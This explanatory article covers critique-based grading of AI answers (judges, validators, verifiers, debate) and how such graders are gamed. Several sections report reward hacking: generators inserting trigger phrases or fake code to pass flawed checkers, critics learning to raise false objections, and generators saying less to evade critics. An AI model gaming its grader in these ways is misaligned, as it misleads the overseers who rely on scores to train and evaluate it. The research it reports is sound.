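# Grading AI Answers by Adversarial Critique, and How Such Graders Are Gamed

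## What is critique-based grading, and why attack an answer in order to score it?

Critique-based grading scores an AI system's answers by attacking them. One model answers a question, a second model criticizes the answer, and a judge decides whether the criticism is valid. Developers use the score mainly to train the first model. The method is most appealing for work that no program can check.

Suppose a language model writes a nine-step proof of a statement in algebra, and step 4 divides both sides of an equation by x − y. A second model reads the proof and objects that x and y may be equal, in which case step 4 divides by zero. The judge, a third model or a person, then only has to check whether an earlier step established that x and y differ. If one did, the objection is false and the proof should keep its marks. Otherwise, the proof has a gap.

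The generator is the model that answers, the critic is the model that objects, and the grader is the whole system that turns an answer into a score. A judge that reads answers without a critic is also a grader, and experiments commonly use it for comparison. Ground truth is the correct verdict on an answer, known independently of the grader, such as whether a proof really has a hole. Most experiments use mathematics, code or logic puzzles because nobody can count the grader's mistakes without ground truth.

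### What a grade does in training

In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, the grader scores each answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring answers more likely. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and still used to train its V4 models in 2026. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains, GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

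Say the generator writes four proofs of the same statement, and their scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.22.

| Proof | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Only score differences within the group affect what the model learns. A harsher judge that took 0.3 off every proof's score would leave the last column unchanged. If all four proofs received the same score, high or low, the column would be all zeros and the model would learn nothing from the question. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that groups with identical scores are common even when the grader makes no mistakes.

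The rule also sets no minimum standard for an answer. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts. Suppose all four proofs are wrong, but a judge that scores 1 or 0 accepts one of them. That proof gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, the same as if the accepted proof were correct.

The critic in critique-based grading is unrelated to the "critic" in older reinforcement learning methods. Those methods train a separate network, called the critic, to predict from a half-finished answer how much reward is still to come. That network does not write objections, and GRPO removed it.

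### Where grades come from

People are the oldest source of grades. In the standard pipeline that Shen and colleagues describe, annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to those preferences and then train the generator against it. The reward model scores most of the generator's answers by predicting what people would prefer, since nobody can read every answer that a training run produces.

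The second source, used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs submitted code against tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with the recent progress of reasoning models. Checking answers this way takes little compute, and developers have valued it for being hard to fool. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek left learned reward models out of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, because it found that they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training.

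Answer checkers make mistakes, mostly by being too strict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on mathematics problems. The answers they passed were right more than 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, often because the format was unexpected ("3 hours" where the key has "180 minutes"). More seriously, these checkers check only the final answer, so they pass a solution that reaches the right number through a division by zero, and they can't grade a proof, which has no final number to compare.

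Much of what people want from AI systems has no answer key. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call such tasks "fuzzy" and work with two, short stories and plans for research experiments. Code is partly fuzzy too, because tests can show that a program runs but not that another engineer will be able to maintain it. For a similar reason, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, adds a model that scores against a written rubric.

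So developers turn to a third source, a model acting as judge. Training on a model's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Two systems that write long research reports are trained this way. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge model gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of a list of criteria written for the particular question. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the weighted result makes up half of the reward. The rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think RLAIF could become the dominant way of training models on tasks without ground truth. One reason, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton give in a blog post with the same title, is that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words),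 far more than a person could grade at the speed training requires.

### Why add a critic

A judge working alone must find any flaw in an answer and decide whether it is real. Finding it is usually harder. An error in a nine-step proof could be anywhere, so the judge must check every step, including the ones that look routine, before concluding that there is none. Once an objection points to step 4, the judge only has to check that step and the earlier parts of the proof it relies on. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from this gap and proposes training a system to point out flaws, since an answer may contain one too subtle for the judge to detect. People show the same gap. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an experiment in which readers of summaries found 50% more flaws when they had a model's critiques in front of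 them.

Telling the judge to look harder for errors could provide some of this benefit. The main reason to use a separate critic is that it can be stronger than the judge. A developer training a new model will often use an older or cheaper one as the judge, and the new model may soon make errors that the judge cannot find. If the new model is also the critic, it can get better at finding faults as its answers improve. This is why Kenton and colleagues hope the method will scale.

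The argument for critique-based grading assumes that the critic will find real flaws where they exist and that the judge can tell them from invented ones. Neither is guaranteed. A critic that objects to step 4 of every proof, whatever that step contains, doesn't help the judge, and if the judge tends to believe it, correct proofs lose marks. Critique-based grading can therefore fail because of spurious critiques, as well as the familiar problem of bad answers that look good.

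The idea goes back to 2018, when Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. OpenAI trained models to critique summaries in 2022 and trained CriticGPT to critique code in 2024. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind and at least one other group published experiments in which they trained a generator and a critic together and measured the effect on the answers.

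### Counting a grader's mistakes

A judge might grade 100 answers, 60 of them right and 40 wrong, and accept 54 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 16 (false positives) | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, here 16 of 40, or 40%. A false negative is a right answer that the grader rejects, and the false negative rate here is 6 of 60, or 10%. These rates are ordinary. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the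 right ones.

The judge in the table gives the correct verdict 78 times in 100, which sounds respectable until one notices that a judge accepting everything, unread, would score 60. Researchers therefore prefer measures that give no credit for a lopsided mix of answers. One is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement with ground truth, 0 for chance and negative for a judge that is wrong more often than chance would make it. It multiplies the two cells of correct verdicts, subtracts the product of the two cells of errors, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

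MCC = (54 × 24 − 16 × 6) / √(60 × 40 × 70 × 30) = 1,200 / 2,245 ≈ 0.53

A judge that accepts every answer gets a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0 by convention. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, so it reflects when a judge has become too lenient or too severe.

The other common measure is macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of two proportions. Of the 70 answers the judge accepted, 54 are right (77%), and those 54 make up 90% of the 60 right answers, which gives an F1 of 0.83. Of the 30 it rejected, 24 are wrong (80%), and those 24 make up 60% of the 40 wrong answers, which gives 0.69. Macro-F1 is therefore about 0.76. A judge cannot score well by handling only the more common kind of answer, and accepting every answer here gives a macro-F1 of 0.38.

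### When the grade becomes a target

Reward hacking means raising the score a grader gives without doing the intended task better. Whether a grader's mistakes lead to reward hacking depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose first that the judge in the table errs at random. A right answer then scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so right answers still score higher in most groups, and training still favors them, but more weakly. Gupta and Joshi state that, in general, the training signal is multiplied by J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate), which is 0.5 here. In theory, as long as J stays above zero, the model still learns in the right direction but more slowly, though they add that under a fixed training budget it can also end up somewhat worse.

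Now suppose the 16 wrong answers were accepted because each opens with "It is well known that", and the judge accepts any answer that does. A one-off test would not distinguish this judge from the first one, since both produce the same table. In training, an answer with the phrase always scores 1.0, while a careful correct answer without it scores 0.9 on average. The phrase is also much easier to learn than algebra. Some way into training, the generator might produce 50 right answers in the old style, of which the judge accepts 45, and 50 wrong ones that all carry the phrase. With no change to the judge, the average score would have risen from 0.70 to 0.95, while accuracy would have fallen from 60% to 50% and the judge's MCC from 0.53 to −0.23.

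Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran this kind of experiment. They took a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers, planted one known defect in it at a time, and trained small language models with it. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model stalled below its potential. It put the word at the front and kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, but had little left to gain from improving. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model collapsed. It began writing imitation code followed by an invented output, and according to Gupta and Joshi's review, 0.6% of its answers were correct at the end, against 85.6% under the undamaged checker. Such a collapse could follow even when the false positive rate started very low,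 because nearly all answers may later trigger a defect that hardly any triggered at first.

Higher accuracy on a fixed test is weak evidence that a grader will remain reliable when used to train a model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to recognise correct mathematics answers, and it was more accurate than the untuned version on their test set. But it did worse as part of a training reward. The model being trained found patterns that the fine-tuned grader wrongly accepted, and the best model from that run averaged 55.6% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% using the untuned grader.

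A hackable grader can still be useful for a while, which makes the problem harder to manage. Ye and Benton trained models against a grader of about their own strength and used a much stronger model as a stand-in for ground truth. The stronger model's scores rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred steps, though the timing varied considerably between runs. Ye and Benton had to check these scores every 50 to 100 steps to detect the decline. Stopping at that point recovered only 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. A developer without the stronger model would have seen only the weaker grader's scores.

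## How does a critique become a grade?

A critic writes text, but training requires a number for each answer. Developers have turned the text into a number in three ways. In one, a judge reads the critique and votes on the answer. In another, a validator (a tool or model that tests one specific claim) checks whether the critic's objection is true. In the third, the critic itself scores the answer and is rewarded for scoring as a human expert would. These methods differ most in what the critic is rewarded for, which largely determines the kind of critic that training produces.

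### A judge votes on the answer

Kenton and colleagues used a judge in their experiments with competition-style mathematics problems. The generator works on a problem in a hidden scratchpad, then writes a visible solution ending in a marked final answer. The critic sees the problem and the visible solution, reasons in its own scratchpad, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, but neither scratchpad, and decides whether the final answer is correct.

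The judge does this eight times for each solution, independently. The generator's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes that accept its answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six votes accept the answer, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Using eight votes makes the reward much less noisy than using one. For a solution that the judge accepts three times out of four, the reward's standard deviation is 0.43 with one vote and 0.15 with eight. But extra votes only average out the judge's inconsistency, so they don't help against an objection that fools the judge every time.

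The two rewards always add up to 1, so the critic gains only what the generator loses. If the answer is wrong, a critic that names the error clearly might win seven votes and earn 0.875, which is what a developer wants. If the answer is correct, a critic that admits it will probably earn nothing, while one that raises a false objection and wins two votes earns 0.25. Kenton and colleagues wrote one prompt that told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics behaved the same way under both prompts and rarely conceded.

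One model writes both the solutions and the critiques, under different instructions, and a smaller model that never changes acts as the judge. About half of each training batch goes to solutions and half to critiques. To train the critic, the system samples several critiques of one solution and has the judge vote after reading each. Suppose four critiques leave the generator with 6, 4, 7 and 7 of the judge's 8 votes. Each critique earns the share of votes the generator lost, so the rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. The average is 0.25, so under a method like GRPO only the second critique becomes more likely. Because critiques are compared only with others of the same solution, the critic isn't penalized for being given a correct one. But when the solution is correct, training reinforces whichever critique misled the judge most.

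A critic that exceeds the word limit receives a penalty that grows with the excess. Kenton and colleagues needed this rule because, without a limit, critiques grew long and won on almost every problem. A response with a malformed scratchpad receives −1 whatever the judge decides. In a longer version of the game, the generator also writes a rebuttal before the judge votes, and receives the same reward for the rebuttal as for the solution.

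The judge is told to rule on the final answer and ignore the quality of the reasoning. This makes its mistakes easy to count but its task harder. Suppose the critic correctly points out that step 4 of a solution divides by zero. A judge grading the reasoning could reject the solution at that step. But the final answer may still be right, by luck or because the error didn't matter, and a judge ruling only on the answer may have to solve the problem itself to find out. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of the theoretical advantage of having a critic.

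This reward doesn't depend on an answer key or an outside source, so the method could in principle grade essays or research plans as well as mathematics. Training is slower because each solution needs a critique and eight judge readings, only half of the batch improves the solutions, and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable. However, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than those of a judge working alone.

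### A validator checks one claim

Some objections can be settled without a vote. In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a critic to name the one point in an answer most likely to be wrong, and an external validator checks only that point. They designed the method for answers that must meet many separate requirements, such as a biography in which every fact should be true or a program that should handle every input.

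The reasoning behind it is short. Write R(s, a, c) = 1 if answer a to instruction s meets requirement c, and 0 if it does not. An answer is fully correct when R is 1 for every requirement, which is the same as saying that the smallest value of R over all the requirements is 1. A grader therefore doesn't have to check them all if something can find the one that fails. Finding it is the critic's job, and training becomes a contest over a single quantity:

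max over generators, min over critics, of the expected value of R(s, a, c)

The generator tries to raise the grade and the critic tries to lower it. Checking just the sentence the critic disputes, instead of every sentence, gives an exact grade only if the critic is perfect. If the critic overlooks the false sentence in a biography and disputes a true one, the biography passes.

One of the paper's examples is an eight-sentence biography of Amina Wadud, a scholar of Islam. The critic must return a reason, a sentence number, and a brief statement of the wrong claim. Before training, it objected to the opening sentence, which describes her as a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it chose the sixth sentence, which states that she was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, and objected that the prayer took place in a church hall in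 New York.

The validator then checks whether the cited sentence makes the disputed claim. If it doesn't, the critic gains nothing. If it does, the validator looks the claim up using part of FactScore, a tool that splits a text into single facts and checks each against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic scores 1 and the generator scores 0. If it is true, the scores are reversed.

The models learn from those rewards through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. For each person, the generator writes ten biographies, and the critic disputes four claims in each. The generator's pairs match a biography that survived the disputes, as the better output, with one that failed. In the critic's pairs, the better output is a disputed claim that turned out to be false, and the worse is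 one that turned out to be true or was not in the text.

#### Results on biographies and code

Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with two alternatives. FactTune-FS checks every fact in every biography and trains on the total. ArmoRM, a reward model, gives each biography a single overall score without looking anything up. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 people who were not in the training set. FactScore is the share of facts the tool marks as correct.

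| Training method | FactScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | none |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 0.723 | 23.3 | 8.9 | none |
| Every fact checked (FactTune-FS) | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS on eight-sentence biographies, which contain about 30 separate facts each. Checking every fact in ten biographies of each of the 120 people in the training set takes about 36,000 lookups a round, while checking four disputed claims per biography takes 4,800. The reduction was smaller for four-sentence biographies, at 4.4 times, because they contain only about 17 facts. On descriptions of medical conditions, RLAC used 6.8 times fewer checks and had a FactScore of 0.955, compared with 0.945 for FactTune-FS.

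Checking less could produce a more accurate writer partly because, according to Wu and colleagues, exhaustive checking counts some statements several times. A model can extract "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer", "is a renowned Hong Kong singer" and so on from one sentence that calls Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor. Each goes into the total as if it were a separate fact.

RLAC's gain in accuracy over FactTune-FS is small, and the saving in checks is the firmer result. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training three times with a smaller version of the model, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS averaged 0.793, with standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.017. FactScore supplied both the training signal and the final measurement, so if the generator learned to write falsehoods that FactScore accepts, the measurement would miss them. This overlap doesn't favor RLAC over FactTune-FS,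 which also trained on FactScore, but it does give both an advantage over the reward model.

For code, the critic objects by proposing a test case. In another of the paper's examples, the task is to write a function that resizes, fills or clears a grid of pixels. The untrained critic proposed resizing an empty grid. The trained critic noticed that the code erased the existing picture when resizing, so it proposed enlarging a filled 2 × 2 grid to 3 × 3. The validator runs the test on a reference solution to get the expected output, then on the generator's code, and the generator wins if the outputs match. A language model wrote the reference solutions, and Wu and colleagues kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. A reference solution may still contain a bug or interpret an ambiguous instruction differently from the generator's code, and the validator would then mark correct code as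 wrong.

The gains were smaller on coding. Averaged over five benchmarks, one base model scored 50.8% without training, 49.1% after training against a reward model, 52.3% after training on the full set of tests, and 53.2% with RLAC. A version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions scored 55.1%, 55.3%, 55.9% and 56.6%, in the same order. Again, the methods differed more in the number of tests they ran than in quality. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests, while training on the full set ran 7.86 million, though each test takes little compute. RLAC also trained on 2,000 problems, while the other methods drew on about 22,000.

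#### The critic has to keep learning, and the validator has to be right

Wu and colleagues ran two further tests with the smaller biography model. In the first, they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and the FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. In the second, they froze the critic and trained only the generator. The FactScore reached 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 with a learning critic, but the generator learned to say less, which gave the predictable critic less to attack. The number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8, whereas it rose to 21.6 with a learning critic.

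This evasion is possible because the reward has no term for completeness. A biography made of a few safe sentences gets a reward of 1 whenever the disputed claim is true. In these runs, the trick did not work against a critic that kept learning, apparently because that critic found errors the generator had not learned to avoid. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, reached 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the learning one.

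The validator first compares the disputed claim with the cited sentence, so that the critic can't win points by refuting claims the answer doesn't make. Suppose a biography states that Einstein was born in Germany, and the critic alleges that it puts his birth in New York. A validator that only checked whether Einstein was born in New York would find the claim false and award the point to the critic. Training would then teach the critic to invent absurd claims, since these are the easiest to refute.

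Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, rebuilt this check when they used RLAC as a baseline. Their tasks included judging a speaker's mood or intention from a video clip, and each answer was a label with one to three sentences of justification. A sentence number would have been too coarse for such short answers, so they had the critic copy out the exact words it objected to and state in at most 20 words what those words claimed. A frozen model, shown only the quotation and the stated claim, then decided whether the claim came from the quotation, without considering whether it was true.

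A surviving claim goes to the validator, which receives the clip and the transcript but not the answer being critiqued. Ong and colleagues also hide from the validator that a critic chose the claim, because this information might bias it towards rejection. If the validator reaches no verdict, the critic gets a reward of 0 and the generator gets the average reward of its group, so the generator neither gains nor loses from the validator's failure.

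These tasks have no outside check like Wikipedia or a test run, so Ong and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model they were training as the validator and relied on its judgment of the clip. RLAC raised the model's score from 44.7 to 55.3 on questions about a user's preferences, added 1.5 points for intentions and 2.3 for mood, and lowered the score for recognizing humor by 1.2. Asking the frozen copy whether each answer was correct did about as well on everything except preferences, where it reached 46.7. These results may understate the method, because this was an adapted version and the critic trained on only one answer per clip to save computing time. Still, most of RLAC's appeal lies in settling objections with something more reliable than another model's judgment, which wasn't available here.

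### The critic gives the score

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, called a verifier, to grade proofs as mathematicians do, since proofs rarely come with a source to check them against. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The same model thus writes the critique and assigns the grade, which serves as the reward for the model that generates the proofs.

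To train it, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If the experts gave a proof the score s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier earns

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by a format term, R_format, which is 1 if the response contains a list of issues and a score in the required form, and 0 if it does not. Unlike the other two critics, the verifier gains nothing when the generator fails. It earns as much for recognizing a good proof as for faulting a bad one, so this rule gives it no reason to object to everything.

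The rule still has a loophole, because it rewards a correct score without checking the issues. If the experts gave 0 to the nine-step proof that divides by x − y in step 4, a verifier that also gives it 0 earns the full reward, even if it reports a missing case in step 7 where no case is missing. Shao and colleagues saw this as a critical weakness, because the verifier could invent issues in any flawed proof as long as it got the score right. Such a verifier may be scoring proofs by their general look, which may fail on new kinds of proof. Its comments would also mislead a generator that used them to revise its work.

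Their remedy was to grade the critique as well. Experts rated the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the issues were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give such ratings itself. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, lists what is wrong with the analysis, and scores it. The verifier's reward became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

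where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. In the example above R_score is 1, but R_meta should be 0, and so the reward falls from 1 to 0. Multiplying the terms matters here. If the formula added them, a verifier with accurate scores and imaginary issues could still collect part of the reward.

With the new term in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also served as the training reward, so some of the rise could come from analyses that score higher with the meta-verifier without being more accurate. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after training would have settled this, but Shao and colleagues do not report any.

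#### Paying the generator to admit its errors

The generator's reward also has a part for self-criticism. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to declare the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it add an assessment to every proof, in the verifier's format, and rewarded both:

R = R_format × (0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

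In this formula, R_score measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, and R_meta is the rating of the generator's self-assessment. The table gives the reward for a correctly formatted response, assuming R_meta is 1 where the two scores match.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
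| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw earns 0.24 more than denying it, but fixing the flaw earns far more than either. The generator does best by looking for errors in its proof and repairing them before submitting.

#### Keeping the verifier ahead

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and a verifier trained on earlier proofs begins to miss them. Expert scores also become slower and more expensive to obtain as the proofs get harder. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring by having the verifier analyze each new proof several times and the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported an issue. An analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported issue is confirmed, the label is 1. The remaining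 proofs are sent to experts or discarded.

Like the rest of critique-based grading, the procedure relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. It replaced all human scoring in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment. But if the verifier misses an error on every attempt, the answer containing it enters the training data with a label of 1.

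The system used the same repeated checking to select its final answers in competitions. For each problem it kept a pool of proofs, analyzed each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones to address the reported issues, stopping when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. According to Shao and colleagues, the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 analyses, and where it failed, the generator could usually identify what was wrong with its own proof. This is good evidence that the verifier's approval is informative about correctness on contest problems, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the meta-verifier rather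 than the base model or the very large amount of computation.

### Choosing between the arrangements

The choice depends largely on what a developer can check. If a database or a test run can settle an objection, RLAC needs few checks and leaves little room for rhetoric. If experts can score a sample of answers, a trained verifier can extend their judgment to many more. If neither is available, the developer is left with a judge that votes. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reward a critic. The critic is rewarded when a judge model finds that its critique names a real weakness, that the generator acts on it, and that the revised text is better on that point.

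| | Critic and judge | Critic and validator | Critic as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Kenton and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
| The critic earns reward for | votes against the answer | a disputed claim that proves false | a score that matches the experts', with real issues behind it |
| Main cost | one critique and eight judge readings per answer, and slower training | a few lookups or test runs per answer | expert scores for proofs and for critiques, and a second trained model |
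| Outside check | none | a source or test for every disputed claim | experts at the start, fewer later |
| Weak point | a judge that believes persuasive but false objections, or misses real ones | errors in the source or reference solution, and answers that say too little to dispute | flaws that the verifier overlooks, and invented issues that the meta-verifier accepts |

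## Why might attack and defence favour correct answers?

Critique-based grading can only teach a generator to be right if correct answers hold up under attack better than wrong ones. Theorists have studied when that should happen by treating grading as a game. The generator moves first and chooses an answer, a. The critic reads it and chooses a critique, c. The judge then gives a score, V(a, c), which the generator tries to raise and the critic tries to lower. If both play perfectly, the outcome is

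max over answers a, min over critiques c, of V(a, c)

The order matters because the critic can fit its critique to the answer. Take the nine-step proof that divides by zero in step 4. Suppose the judge would score it 0.9 after an attack on step 7, which is valid, and 0.1 after an attack on step 4. A good critic attacks step 4, so the proof scores 0.1. If a sound proof scores at least 0.8 whatever the critic writes, the generator does best by finding one. This works in general only if the critic can persuade the judge to give every wrong answer a low score but can't do the same to any right answer.

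### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to refute

Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the generator answers that there are 24 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must then split the range in two and give a count for each half. The two counts have to add up to 24, so at least one is wrong, and the critic picks a half with a wrong count. The generator then splits that half, which narrows the range in dispute.

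| Range in dispute | Generator's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 24 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 9 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 3 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 1 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 0 | 1 |
| 95–97 | 0 | 1 |
| 97 | 0 | 1 |

After six splits, the generator has to claim that 97 is not prime, which the judge can check. The judge has done some addition and tested one number instead of a hundred. Doubling the range adds only one split, so about 300 splits would settle a count up to 2^300. If the generator had answered 25 and given true counts throughout, the critic would have had no wrong half to pick.

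Irving and colleagues explain the general point using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer questions in the class P, which a computer can solve in reasonable (polynomial) time. A judge who only has to check a proposed solution can handle NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. Adding one critique lets the judge handle questions one level higher, of the form "is there an answer that survives every objection?" If the two sides can keep replying to each other, the judge can reach PSPACE, which covers anything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe that these classes differ, though nobody has proved it. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge need not read the whole exchange, because the number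 of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

These results assume perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, the critic must know the true count for each half, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^150 steps for numbers up to 2^300. The results also assume a judge who always settles the last small claim correctly. Irving and colleagues doubted that people always would, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The judge must also treat one exposed flaw as decisive, even when the rest of the answer is impressive.

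The main experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", on images of handwritten digits, came close to meeting the paper's assumptions. One program argued for the true digit and another for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier recognized 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels that the debaters chose. But neither program could lie about a pixel, and both searched thousands of continuations before each move, whereas a critic writing prose can make false claims and plans ahead far less.

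Even where honest play wins, training may not produce it. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both sides learn honesty, the critic then loses its skill at spotting lies for lack of practice, and the generator goes back to lying. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the center of research in this area. The older theory guarantees that a proposer has a winning strategy exactly when its answer is correct, but not that a model can learn that strategy.

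### When nobody can find the error

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, largely on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the error. They called this an obfuscated argument.

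Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater denies that it has any, picks some number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. But the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors lie, and someone who could reliably answer such questions could factor the number, which no published method can do. If the dishonest debater splits each range further, nearly every small claim is true, so checking a few of them doesn't reveal the lie.

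If the judge distrusts arguments in which the critic can't point to a flaw, it may also reject honest arguments that are long and fragile. A dishonest critic can insist that a sound thousand-step proof contains an error somewhere, and an honest critic may have nothing better to say about a proof of that length that does contain one. The judge will therefore fail correct answers if it believes such vague objections and pass wrong ones if it dismisses them.

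Barnes and Christiano admit that the factoring example is artificial, since the honest debater could explain why testing for factors is easier than finding them. They describe a more worrying strategy in their physics debates. A debater defending a wrong answer picks a relevant subclaim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, then argues that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending a true claim or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything. As far as they could tell, this worked on every physics question they studied. The honest arguments were no easier to judge. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

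A physicist may know from long experience with similar problems that an answer is wrong, but that experience doesn't help find the bad step in an unfamiliar argument for it. A critic model could have the same limitation. If it can't locate the error in some wrong answers, those answers score well, and training makes the generator produce more like them. This can happen even if the generator isn't trying to obfuscate.

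### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by making the generator write out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The critic names one step, and the judge examines only that step. They prove that if the work takes T steps, the honest side needs only about T log T steps of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T.

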